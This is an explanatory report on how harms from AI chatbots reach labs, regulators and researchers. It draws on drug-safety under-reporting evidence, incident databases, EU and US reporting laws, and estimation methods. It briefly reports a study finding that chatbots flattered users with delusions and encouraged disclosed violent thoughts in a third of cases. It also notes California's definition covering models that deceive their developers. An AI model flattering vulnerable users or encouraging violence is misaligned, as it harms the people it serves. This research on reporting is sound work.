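People can also report potential policy violations and illegal content through OpenAI's *Report Content* web form. OpenAI asks for links to the content where available, but a caller has no link, and a wrong answer about ibuprofen may not break any rule. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared conversation without signing in, but someone must have shared it first.

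Language is another obstacle. On its page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI asks people to write in English. It translates messages in other languages with internal tools and replies in English. The same page gives EU users a phone number, but it belongs to the automated support line, which cannot submit reports. OpenAI lists numbers for that line only in the United States, Canada and Australia, and sends callers with safety issues to the app or the web form. It also separates calls from callers' phone numbers, so it can't retrieve a particular conversation on request. A caller who described an injury on that line could wrongly believe she had reported it.

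Anthropic accepts reports of a wider range of problems and gives an email address for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses", which would cover the ibuprofen answer. But its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks people who report safety issues for enough detail to replicate the problem. Someone using a clinic's app can't see the instructions the developer added to the question, and may not know that the app uses Claude.

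| Channel | What the user needs | Could the Zambian caller use it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's thumbs-down button | The message in ChatGPT | No |
| OpenAI's web form | Internet access and a written description | Only if someone online helps her |
| Gemini's feedback buttons | A Google sign-in and the response on screen | No |
| Anthropic's email address | An email account and enough detail to replicate the problem | Only if someone online helps her |
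| Mistral's web form | Internet access and the content to report | Only if someone online helps her |

Even people who can use these channels face restrictions. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a pupil with a school account can mark an answer as bad but can't add a comment. Google attaches the conversation to the feedback and may keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* invites reports of anything a user considers harmful, but reporting a conversation gives the company the right to access it and use it to improve its services.

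When a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta lets them comment on the answers by typing "/feedback" in the chat. Customers don't need a separate form or have to know which model is involved. A charity whose WhatsApp assistant runs on another company's model could build a similar command, but it would also have to forward serious reports to that company.

A working form doesn't guarantee a reply. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 most harmful answers separately. Within two weeks they received one reply, which did not identify the report it was about. OpenAI may have handled the reports together because they all came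 from one account on one day, and the test did not measure whether anyone acted on them. But a real girl would have had the same reasons to conclude that reporting was pointless. OpenAI now tells people who use the form to expect an acknowledgement.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Nobody has measured what share of AI harms people report, but researchers have measured reporting rates for adverse drug reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that collected data intensively to find drug reactions and counted how many were missing from the local, regional or national reporting system. The median share missing was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

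Even serious drug reactions usually went unreported. In five general-practice studies that compared reactions by severity, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% for serious reactions. In nineteen studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

Reporting rates vary widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. But staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. High reporting rates are therefore possible, at least where specialists see the patients and the reaction is hard to miss.

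A median of 94% unreported means about one drug reaction in 17 was reported, roughly 12 times the rate in the invented example. AI harms could well be reported less often than harms from medicines. Doctors know that drugs have side effects, and a patient can show them a packet with the drug's name on it, whereas spoken advice leaves the patient nothing to show and a doctor may never ask about it.

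Few patients know that they can report a drug reaction themselves. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* (Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from Kanpur, India, in which 77.5% of patients said they would tell their doctor about a reaction, but 82.9% did not know they could report it themselves. In primary care clinics in Ibadan, Nigeria, 4.7% of patients had heard of the reporting system. The invented 0.2 chance that someone knows where to report an AI harm may be too high.

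People who report harm also differ from those who don't. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In all three that found a link between education and reporting, better-educated patients were more likely to report. Single studies found the same for people with higher incomes and people in cities. A reporting channel for AI harms could therefore have the same gap as the labs' usage data, with most reports coming from the users whom labs already observe best.

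### What patients' own reports added

Medicine regulators relied for decades on doctors and other professionals to report adverse drug reactions. When patients began to report directly, their reports did more than duplicate those from professionals. The UK's Yellow Card Scheme accepts reports by post, phone and internet. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery et al., 2011) compared 5,180 patient reports with 20,949 professional reports submitted to the scheme between October 2005 and September 2007.

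Patients described their reactions in more detail than professionals did and more often explained how these had affected their lives. About the same proportion of each group's reports were serious. Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' revealed 47 serious reactions that the official product information did not yet include. Combining the two sets removed some statistical signals, because extra reports can dilute a pattern, but it added more new ones. The scheme produced these results even though only 8.5% of the public had heard of it in 2009.

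The Dutch national centre Lareb examined 150 drug safety signals from 2010 to 2015 in *The contribution of direct patient reported ADRs to drug safety signals*. Patients' reports of adverse drug reactions (ADRs) were especially important for psychiatric reactions and for problems after a switch to a generic version of a drug. A patient may feel these changes before a doctor can see them, just as a chatbot user might feel distress after long conversations before anyone else can see it.

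Reports from professionals can't fully replace reports from patients. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a literature review in which 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from healthcare providers' voluntary reports.

### Building a channel for callers

The simplest design for a voice line is a keypad option after each answer, such as "Press 9 if this answer was wrong or has caused a problem". Callers learn about the option while using the line, and they don't need internet access, literacy or a second number to report. Costa and colleagues found that some patients would report drug reactions if the process were easier, and Aslam and colleagues list simple, user-friendly platforms among the things that help.

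The main weakness is timing, because the woman hears the advice before her ankles swell and has nothing to report yet. An immediate key press mostly catches answers that were confusing, inaudible or obviously wrong. The operator should therefore offer the same option at the start of later calls, in general words that don't reveal what anyone asked before. It could also keep the recording of any answer a caller marks, so the evidence still exists if an injury follows.

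Staff can collect a fuller account through a free callback number. The caller rings and hangs up before anyone answers, and staff phone back at the operator's expense. A Bemba speaker can then ask which tablets the woman took, when she heard the advice and when the swelling began. This makes her more likely to use the channel and to be understood, but it requires paid staff and a time when she can talk safely.

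Health workers can help people who don't call. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) found that one reason patients reported was that a health professional had asked them to. But health workers also have to know how to report. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of the health professionals in the studies it reviewed did not know how to report a drug reaction. A worker who passed on an assistant's bad advice may also be reluctant to report it. In many villages a shopkeeper is easier to reach than a clinic, but the shopkeeper may have sold the ibuprofen and may know the woman's family. An operator that uses health workers or shopkeepers should also let people report without going through them.

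Anonymous reporting makes it safer to come forward but harder for staff to follow up. In the invented example, suppose anonymity raised the chance of daring to report from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowered the chance of being understood from 0.5 to 0.3, because staff could not ask for missing details. The product of the two would fall slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. It is better to let callers choose whether to be anonymous, and to give those who do a report number they can quote if they call again.

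Feedback matters mainly because it encourages future reports. Patients in the studies reviewed by Al Dweik and colleagues wanted a personal response and wanted to spare others the same reaction. Costa and colleagues found that a lack of feedback or action on earlier reports discouraged people from reporting. A voice line could play a short message to everyone who calls: "Callers told us that our advice about a painkiller was wrong, and we have corrected it." This would show callers that reporting works, and nothing would need to be sent to the phone of the person who reported the problem.

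The evidence for these designs is indirect. Most of it comes from patients explaining why they did or didn't report a drug reaction, and few people can reliably say what would have changed their minds. Rao and colleagues list the burden of monitoring on users as an open question. An operator could test the keypad option by offering it to a random half of callers for a month and comparing how many confirmed problems each half reported by any route.

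### Fear, floods and misread counts

People who depend on a free service may worry that a complaint will end it. They have some reason to, since a careful operator would stop the AI answers after several dangerous ones. The closest evidence again comes from medicine. *Assessment of public awareness and perspectives towards adverse drug reaction reporting system*, a study in Karachi, suggests that patients may keep quiet to protect their relationship with their doctors. An operator can promise that a nurse's phone line will stay open whatever happens to the AI, and make sure reporting doesn't use up one of the caller's free calls.

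The phone's owner may be a more immediate danger. A confirmation text or an unexpected callback can reveal that a woman complained, so staff should contact her only if she asks them to. The keypad option on the ordinary line is the safer default.

An easy channel will also attract minor complaints. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* suggests that the EU's drug-reaction database grew mainly because people who are not health professionals sent in more non-serious reports after a change in the law. Suppose a phone line gives 20,000 answers a month and callers press 9 to complain about 3% of them. Staff would need 100 hours to review the 600 complaints at ten minutes each. If a second recorded question asks whether anyone has been hurt and 30 callers say yes, staff can review those cases in five hours. They should also spend ten hours checking a random 60 of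 the other 570, because someone with swollen ankles may not think of herself as hurt.

An operator that forwards hundreds of unchecked complaints to the lab from one address could lose its channel for reporting serious ones. Anthropic says that it may, after a warning, stop processing notices from users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

The most damaging mistake is to read a low count as a low rate of harm. If each harm has a one in 200 chance of producing a report, a service could harm about 600 people and still have a 5% chance of receiving no reports. The opposite mistake is to read a rise in reports as a rise in harm, which penalizes operators who make reporting easier. In the earlier example, a better channel multiplied reports by six, so reports would triple even if the operator also halved the number of harms. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023) note in *Under-reporting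 of adverse drug reactions* that Ghana's drug-reaction reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Better reporting is a much more likely explanation than medicines becoming nearly ten times as dangerous.

An operator can estimate its own reporting rate as the medical studies did, by finding harms through interviews or clinics and checking how many had already been reported to it. A precise estimate requires many cases. If interviewers found 20 injured callers and only one had reported the injury, the best estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

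## Reading incident reports from intermediaries and civil society

Some people do report harm, but often not to the lab. A widow may talk to a newspaper, a patient's sister may write to a support group, or a family may sue. Anyone who uses a collection of such cases needs to know how they got into it, because that largely determines which harms it contains.

### How cases enter each collection

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public index of harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and AIID staff review submissions and look for further cases. Booth (2026) describes it in Time as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also relies on the news, but software collects the articles and an AI system labels them. The tracker behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses language models to classify AIID's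 entries by cause, type of harm and severity.

Other collections start from the people affected. The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people with delusions linked to chatbots, had collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Meetali Jain, a lawyer who runs the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that about 250 people had contacted her organisation about chatbot harms since May 2024.

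| Collection | How a case gets in | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a report, or staff find one, usually in the news | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software groups news articles about the same event | About 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative tracker | A language model classifies AIID's entries | 1,600 incidents |
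| Human Line Project | Volunteers search online forums, and people write in | Almost 450 stories in June 2026 |
| Tech Justice Law Project | People contact a lawyer | About 250 people by July 2026 |
| Court filings | Someone finds a lawyer willing to sue | Seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 alone |
| Digital-rights groups | People call a helpline or meet a researcher | No combined total |
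| API customers and operators | Staff tell the lab or a funder, usually in private | No public total |

Adding these counts together would count some cases more than once. All of MIT's entries come from AIID, which draws on many of the same articles as the OECD monitor, and the Human Line Project refers people to Jain.

The OECD total is about ten times AIID's, partly because the monitor also counts hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. One entry from October 2026 is about a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned about superintelligence. The software also splits some events into several entries. Of the 17 latest entries on the monitor's front page in early October, three were about the same wave of attacks on South Korean financial firms, and two were about the same fake video of an Indian actress.

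Digital-rights organisations are closer to many of the users whom labs can barely observe. The Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan runs a helpline for online harassment, Paradigm Initiative reports on digital rights across Africa, and Derechos Digitales studies governments' use of AI in Latin America. Their work has concentrated on harassment, surveillance and state power, so it could easily miss a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine. An investigator can still ask their helpline staff whether callers have mentioned advice from a chatbot. These groups also know which phone services people use and whom callers trust.

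Operators may know of injuries that the press never reports, but they rarely disclose them. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

### What the shares measure

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation made up 18%, political influence 17%, errors in legal and other formal records 13%, robots and vehicles 12%, and synthetic sexual images 8%. Another 11 incidents (7%) were chatbot cases involving self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. At least six of those concerned attacks on other people or threats against them, so very few of the 148 involve a person injured by following a chatbot's answer.

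These percentages reflect what people publish and what editors look for. A deepfake of a politician circulates in public, and a judge may write an opinion about an invented quotation, but a bad answer on a private call leaves no public record for a reporter to find. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes around half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, but that share doesn't indicate how most people use AI.

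One person's research can change the shares by country. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents, about 10%, concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. For an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covered 109 new incidents, Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan media. A few weeks of reading Zambian newspapers and listening to Bemba radio might raise Zambia's count just as sharply, even if the number of people harmed there stayed the same.

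Of the 17 OECD entries, six were tagged with the United States, four with South Korea, two with India, and one each with Japan, Vietnam, Türkiye, North Korea and Germany. None was from Africa or Latin America. Seventeen entries are too few to estimate a country's share of the whole monitor, but they show why an auditor shouldn't expect a news feed to fill the gaps in a lab's own data.

Atherton doesn't break the incidents down by language. Research on chat logs can narrow the range of languages further. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) excluded non-English logs from its sample.

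Severity ratings are also unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers each read the reports of ten incidents and rated ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.31. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final, negotiated ratings at least that well, so they are a reasonable way to sort many reports. But an incomplete news story can mislead both people and models, since neither can recover details the journalist left out, such as a dose.

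### Harms that outsiders documented first

*Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes how the Human Line Project began. In March 2025, a relative of Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec, announced that he had created a sentient ChatGPT persona. Police found that the relative apparently hadn't eaten or slept for days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. Brisson sent questionnaires to over 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them reported a hospital stay or a death. Brisson launched the group at the end of March.

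In August, according to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI described changes meant to make ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. In late October, seven months after Brisson started collecting cases, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. By late November the group had more than 240 cases. OpenAI's estimates can't be used to work out how many cases the group missed, because they include signs of distress from any cause, while the group collected stories from people who blamed a chatbot.

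Outside researchers have also studied such conversations in detail. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through the Human Line Project, and used a language model to label 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed flattery or other signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. In its October post, OpenAI also scored its updated GPT-5 model at about 92% for desired behaviour on test conversations about mental health. That score measures replies against OpenAI's own standard, whereas Moore and colleagues studied real conversations in which people say they were harmed.

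Because the researchers chose logs that showed delusions, their percentages don't indicate how chatbots usually behave. Some of the participants had also appeared in the press, so a newspaper story, a support group's file and an entry in an academic dataset may all describe the same person. The group removed identifying details from the logs it passed on, which makes such overlaps hard to detect.

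Megan Garcia contacted Jain in May 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the companion app Character.AI. Her lawsuit alleges that the company caused his death, and Patriquin reports that the suit appears to be the first of its kind in a US federal court. Although Character.AI ran the service, the public learned about the conversations largely through Garcia and her lawyers. The company later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

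Court filings have an advantage over every other source in the table, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. A complaint may also quote long exchanges that no journalist has seen. But a complaint is one side's account, and lawyers select cases they think they can win, so they favour clients with saved conversations, a severe injury and a defendant within the court's reach. A settlement can end a case before anyone establishes what caused the harm. An investigator should record the quoted messages, the medical facts and the claim about cause separately, and note which the company disputes.

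*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty about the cause, the extent of harm and the technology involved is unavoidable when recording incidents.

### Looking for a case on a basic phone, wrapper or shared account

No title among AIID incidents 1471 to 1592 describes a user injured by advice from a voice line on a basic phone. Some of the incidents involve phone calls, but the people harmed were targets of misuse. In one case, scammers used a cloned voice to convince a mother in California that they had kidnapped her daughter.

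A few incident reports involve wrappers. According to one AIID entry, the legal assistant CoCounsel produced false quotations in a US criminal case. CoCounsel's maker, Thomson Reuters, uses models from OpenAI and other labs. Courts are unusually good at catching this kind of error because opposing lawyers and judges can look up a quotation.

The closest case involving a death dates from March 2023, when, according to Wikipedia, a Belgian man died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot called Eliza on the app Chai. His widow gave the chat logs to the media. Press reports at the time said Chai had adapted GPT-J, an open model that a company can run itself. If so, Chai was not a wrapper in the sense used here, and no outside lab could have noticed the conversations.

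Harm on shared and resold accounts has come to light in other ways. A person in Saudi Arabia who bought a shared ChatGPT account told researchers they had found a girl's photos and medical information in it, a breach of her privacy. Anthropic discovered the fake dating profiles run through resold Claude accounts through its own investigation, so a lab can sometimes find harm on unofficial routes before outsiders do.

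The lack of phone-line cases is no evidence that phone lines are safe. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the 614,000 answers on the Zambian line harmed someone, for a total of 614 harms. If one harm in 200 led to a report, as in the earlier invented example, and one report in 50 led to a news story, we would expect 614 / 10,000, or about 0.06, stories. A database built from news would almost certainly contain none of these harms. The rule that gives an upper bound on the harm rate when a random sample contains no harms doesn't apply here, because incident titles are not a random sample of calls.

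### Who has to report an injury by law

Lawmakers have begun to require incident reports, mainly from the companies that develop the models.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Includes a death or serious harm to one person's health | Under the code, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | Applies since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
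| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Includes a death or serious harm to one person's health | 10 days for a death, 15 for most other incidents | Rules for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |
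| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this category. The code of practice offers one way to comply and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The first report must describe the harm, the victim, the model and the chain of events as far as the company knows them. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the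 incident.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as its starting date, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the rules that define and govern high-risk systems apply to the listed uses only from 2 December 2027, so Article 73 has little to apply to before then.

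SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Critical safety incidents are, roughly, deaths or injuries caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control over a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a biological weapon attack.

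Suppose a woman in Zambia asks a charity's voice line about ibuprofen, takes the dose it recommends and goes to hospital with kidney failure. Her injury would be serious enough to report under Article 55. But the lab is the one with the duty to report, and under the code the reporting period starts only when the lab learns that its model was involved. The lab may have a transcript with no name, and the charity has no duty under Article 55 to pass on the hospital's diagnosis. It is also unclear whether the lab would have to tell the AI Office about an injury outside the EU.

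Article 73 wouldn't help her even after 2027, because providers report to the authorities of the EU country where an incident occurred, and hers occurred in Zambia. A phone line that gives general health information also may not count as high-risk. That could still be true if the same charity served callers in France, although a service that qualified as a medical device would face separate rules.

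SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't require anyone to report her injury, because it is a single injury from ordinary bad advice. Even 200 identical injuries wouldn't have to be reported unless they arose in one of the ways the laws describe. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, but a wrong dose would fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

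The code requires companies to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. This helps little if the lab deleted the conversation after 30 days and first hears of the injury after 90. An operator shouldn't wait for a legal duty. It can preserve the exchange, tell the lab and, with the woman's agreement, report the drug reaction to Zambia's medicines regulator. The report to the regulator should mention the voice line, since a standard drug reaction report might list only the ibuprofen.

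### Why intermediaries stay silent

A charity that discovers an injury may harm itself by reporting it. Its funder may prefer to support a service with no reported injuries. A phone company could drop the service to protect its own reputation, and a government partner could withdraw permission. The lab could suspend the charity's API access, or a contract could make internal findings confidential. Much of the benefit of a report goes to other operators, who learn to avoid the same mistake without taking these risks.

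Suppose a charity that runs a helpline believes that reporting an incident gives it a 20% chance of losing a $150,000 grant. Its expected loss is $30,000, which might pay a nurse for a year. A director who thinks the helpline helps most callers can see staying silent as the responsible choice. If every operator reasons this way, the lab hears mainly from organisations with little to lose, and the operators who report look more dangerous than those who don't.

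The US aviation industry has tackled this problem by letting pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations if they report them within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. This encourages people to report near misses, which would otherwise leave little trace.

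*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar approach for flaws that outside researchers find in AI systems. It calls for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw may affect. The proposal draws on computer security, where a researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw on demand. An injury to someone who used a voice line is harder to demonstrate, and the report may contain a patient's medical details.

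Current protections cover few of the people who run these lines. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but not an employee of a Zambian charity. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. The statement also gives no protection against a funder or a lab.

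A lab could promise in its contracts not to suspend a customer merely for reporting an injury in good faith. Funders could promise not to cut a grant for the same reason, and pay for the investigation separately. An independent body could receive the reports, remove names and warn other operators that use the same model. These protections should cover only the act of reporting. If a charity reports an injury after ignoring three earlier warnings about the same dose, the injured woman should still be able to claim compensation and find out what went wrong.

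### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

When two organisations collect cases separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a support group knows of 60 people harmed by a certain assistant, a clinic network knows of 40, and 8 people are on both lists. The group therefore knows 8 of the clinics' 40 cases, or 20%. If it knows the same share of all cases, its 60 cases are 20% of the total:

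total = 60 / (8/40) = 60 × 40 / 8 = 300

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 different people, so about 208 would be unknown to both.

The estimate is imprecise because the two organisations have only eight people in common. A standard correction for small samples gives (61 × 41 / 9) − 1, or about 277, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 140 to 420. Missed matches would also inflate the estimate. If two of the eight people used different names with the two organisations and nobody noticed, the overlap would appear to be six and the simple estimate would rise to 400.

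The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Press coverage breaks this assumption. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man who contacted the Human Line Project after reading about it in a newspaper, and the Pulitzer Center published the story of a Grok user who came across the group in his phone's news feed. People who follow such coverage are more likely both to find a support group and to find a lawyer or tell a doctor about the chatbot.

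In the next example there really are 300 cases, and press coverage has reached 50 of the people involved.

| | All cases | Support group | Clinics | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by press coverage | 50 | 35 | 30 | 21 |
| Not reached | 250 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 40 | 22 |

The lists are the same size as before but now have 22 people in common, so the estimate is 60 × 40 / 22, or about 109. The analyst would miss almost two thirds of the cases. Estimating each row separately gives 35 × 30 / 21 = 50 and 25 × 10 / 1 = 250, which add up to the true total. In practice the second figure would be very unreliable because it depends on a single match, and one more match would halve it to 125.

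Referrals also inflate the overlap between lists. The Human Line Project put Allan Brooks, a Canadian who later sued OpenAI, in touch with Jain's organisation. Comparing the Project's 450 stories with Jain's 250 contacts would therefore give too low a total, even if both organisations agreed to match names. The estimate can also be too high if being on one list keeps people off the other, which makes the overlap too small. This could happen if lawyers tell clients not to speak to a support group.

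A more serious problem than either of these is that some people could never appear on either list. If the assistant had also harmed 1,000 callers who had no internet access and lived far from the clinics, the lists would still contain 60 and 40 people, with 8 on both, and the estimate would still be 300. The estimate covers only people who have some chance of being on both lists. To include the callers, investigators would need a source that can reach them, such as interviews in randomly chosen villages.

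### From reports to action

An operator often has to act before anyone knows how many people use its service. It can start by checking whether the reported answer was dangerous, which it can do without a user count or even proof that anyone was injured. If test callers ask about ibuprofen and hear the same wrong dose, the operator should correct it whether the line has 1,000 callers or a million.

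| What the operator knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| One credible report of a life-threatening answer | Contact the person safely, save the records, make test calls that day and pause AI answers on the subject |
| Test callers get the same answer | Correct it, look for others who received it, and warn the lab and other operators using the model |
| Test callers can't reproduce it | Check the transcription, the model version and any stored profile before rejecting the report |
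| Several separate reports of less serious harm | Have experts read a random sample of exchanges on that subject |
| No reports | Continue routine test calls and reviews |

To decide whether reports are separate, staff should trace each one to the person harmed and count people instead of articles or complaints. Ten news stories about one man count as one case. Reports of the same wrong answer from two people who have never heard of each other are much stronger evidence, particularly if neither had read about it first.

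Confirmed cases also give a minimum rate if the operator can work out the maximum number of users. Suppose the operator confirms three injuries, and the phone company says that 36,000 numbers have called the line. If no more than five people share each phone, there are at most 180,000 users, and at least 0.0017% of them have been injured. The true rate could be hundreds of times higher. A funder who wants to compare the line with another service needs a random sample from each.

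Larger decisions require more evidence. Closing a whole health line could leave callers with no advice, so the operator should first ask what callers would do without it. The operator can often pause only the AI answers about medicines. Before acting, it should write down the conditions for resuming those answers, as in the plan for the Zambian health line. A month without complaints shouldn't be enough, since the people who heard the wrong dose may have stopped calling.
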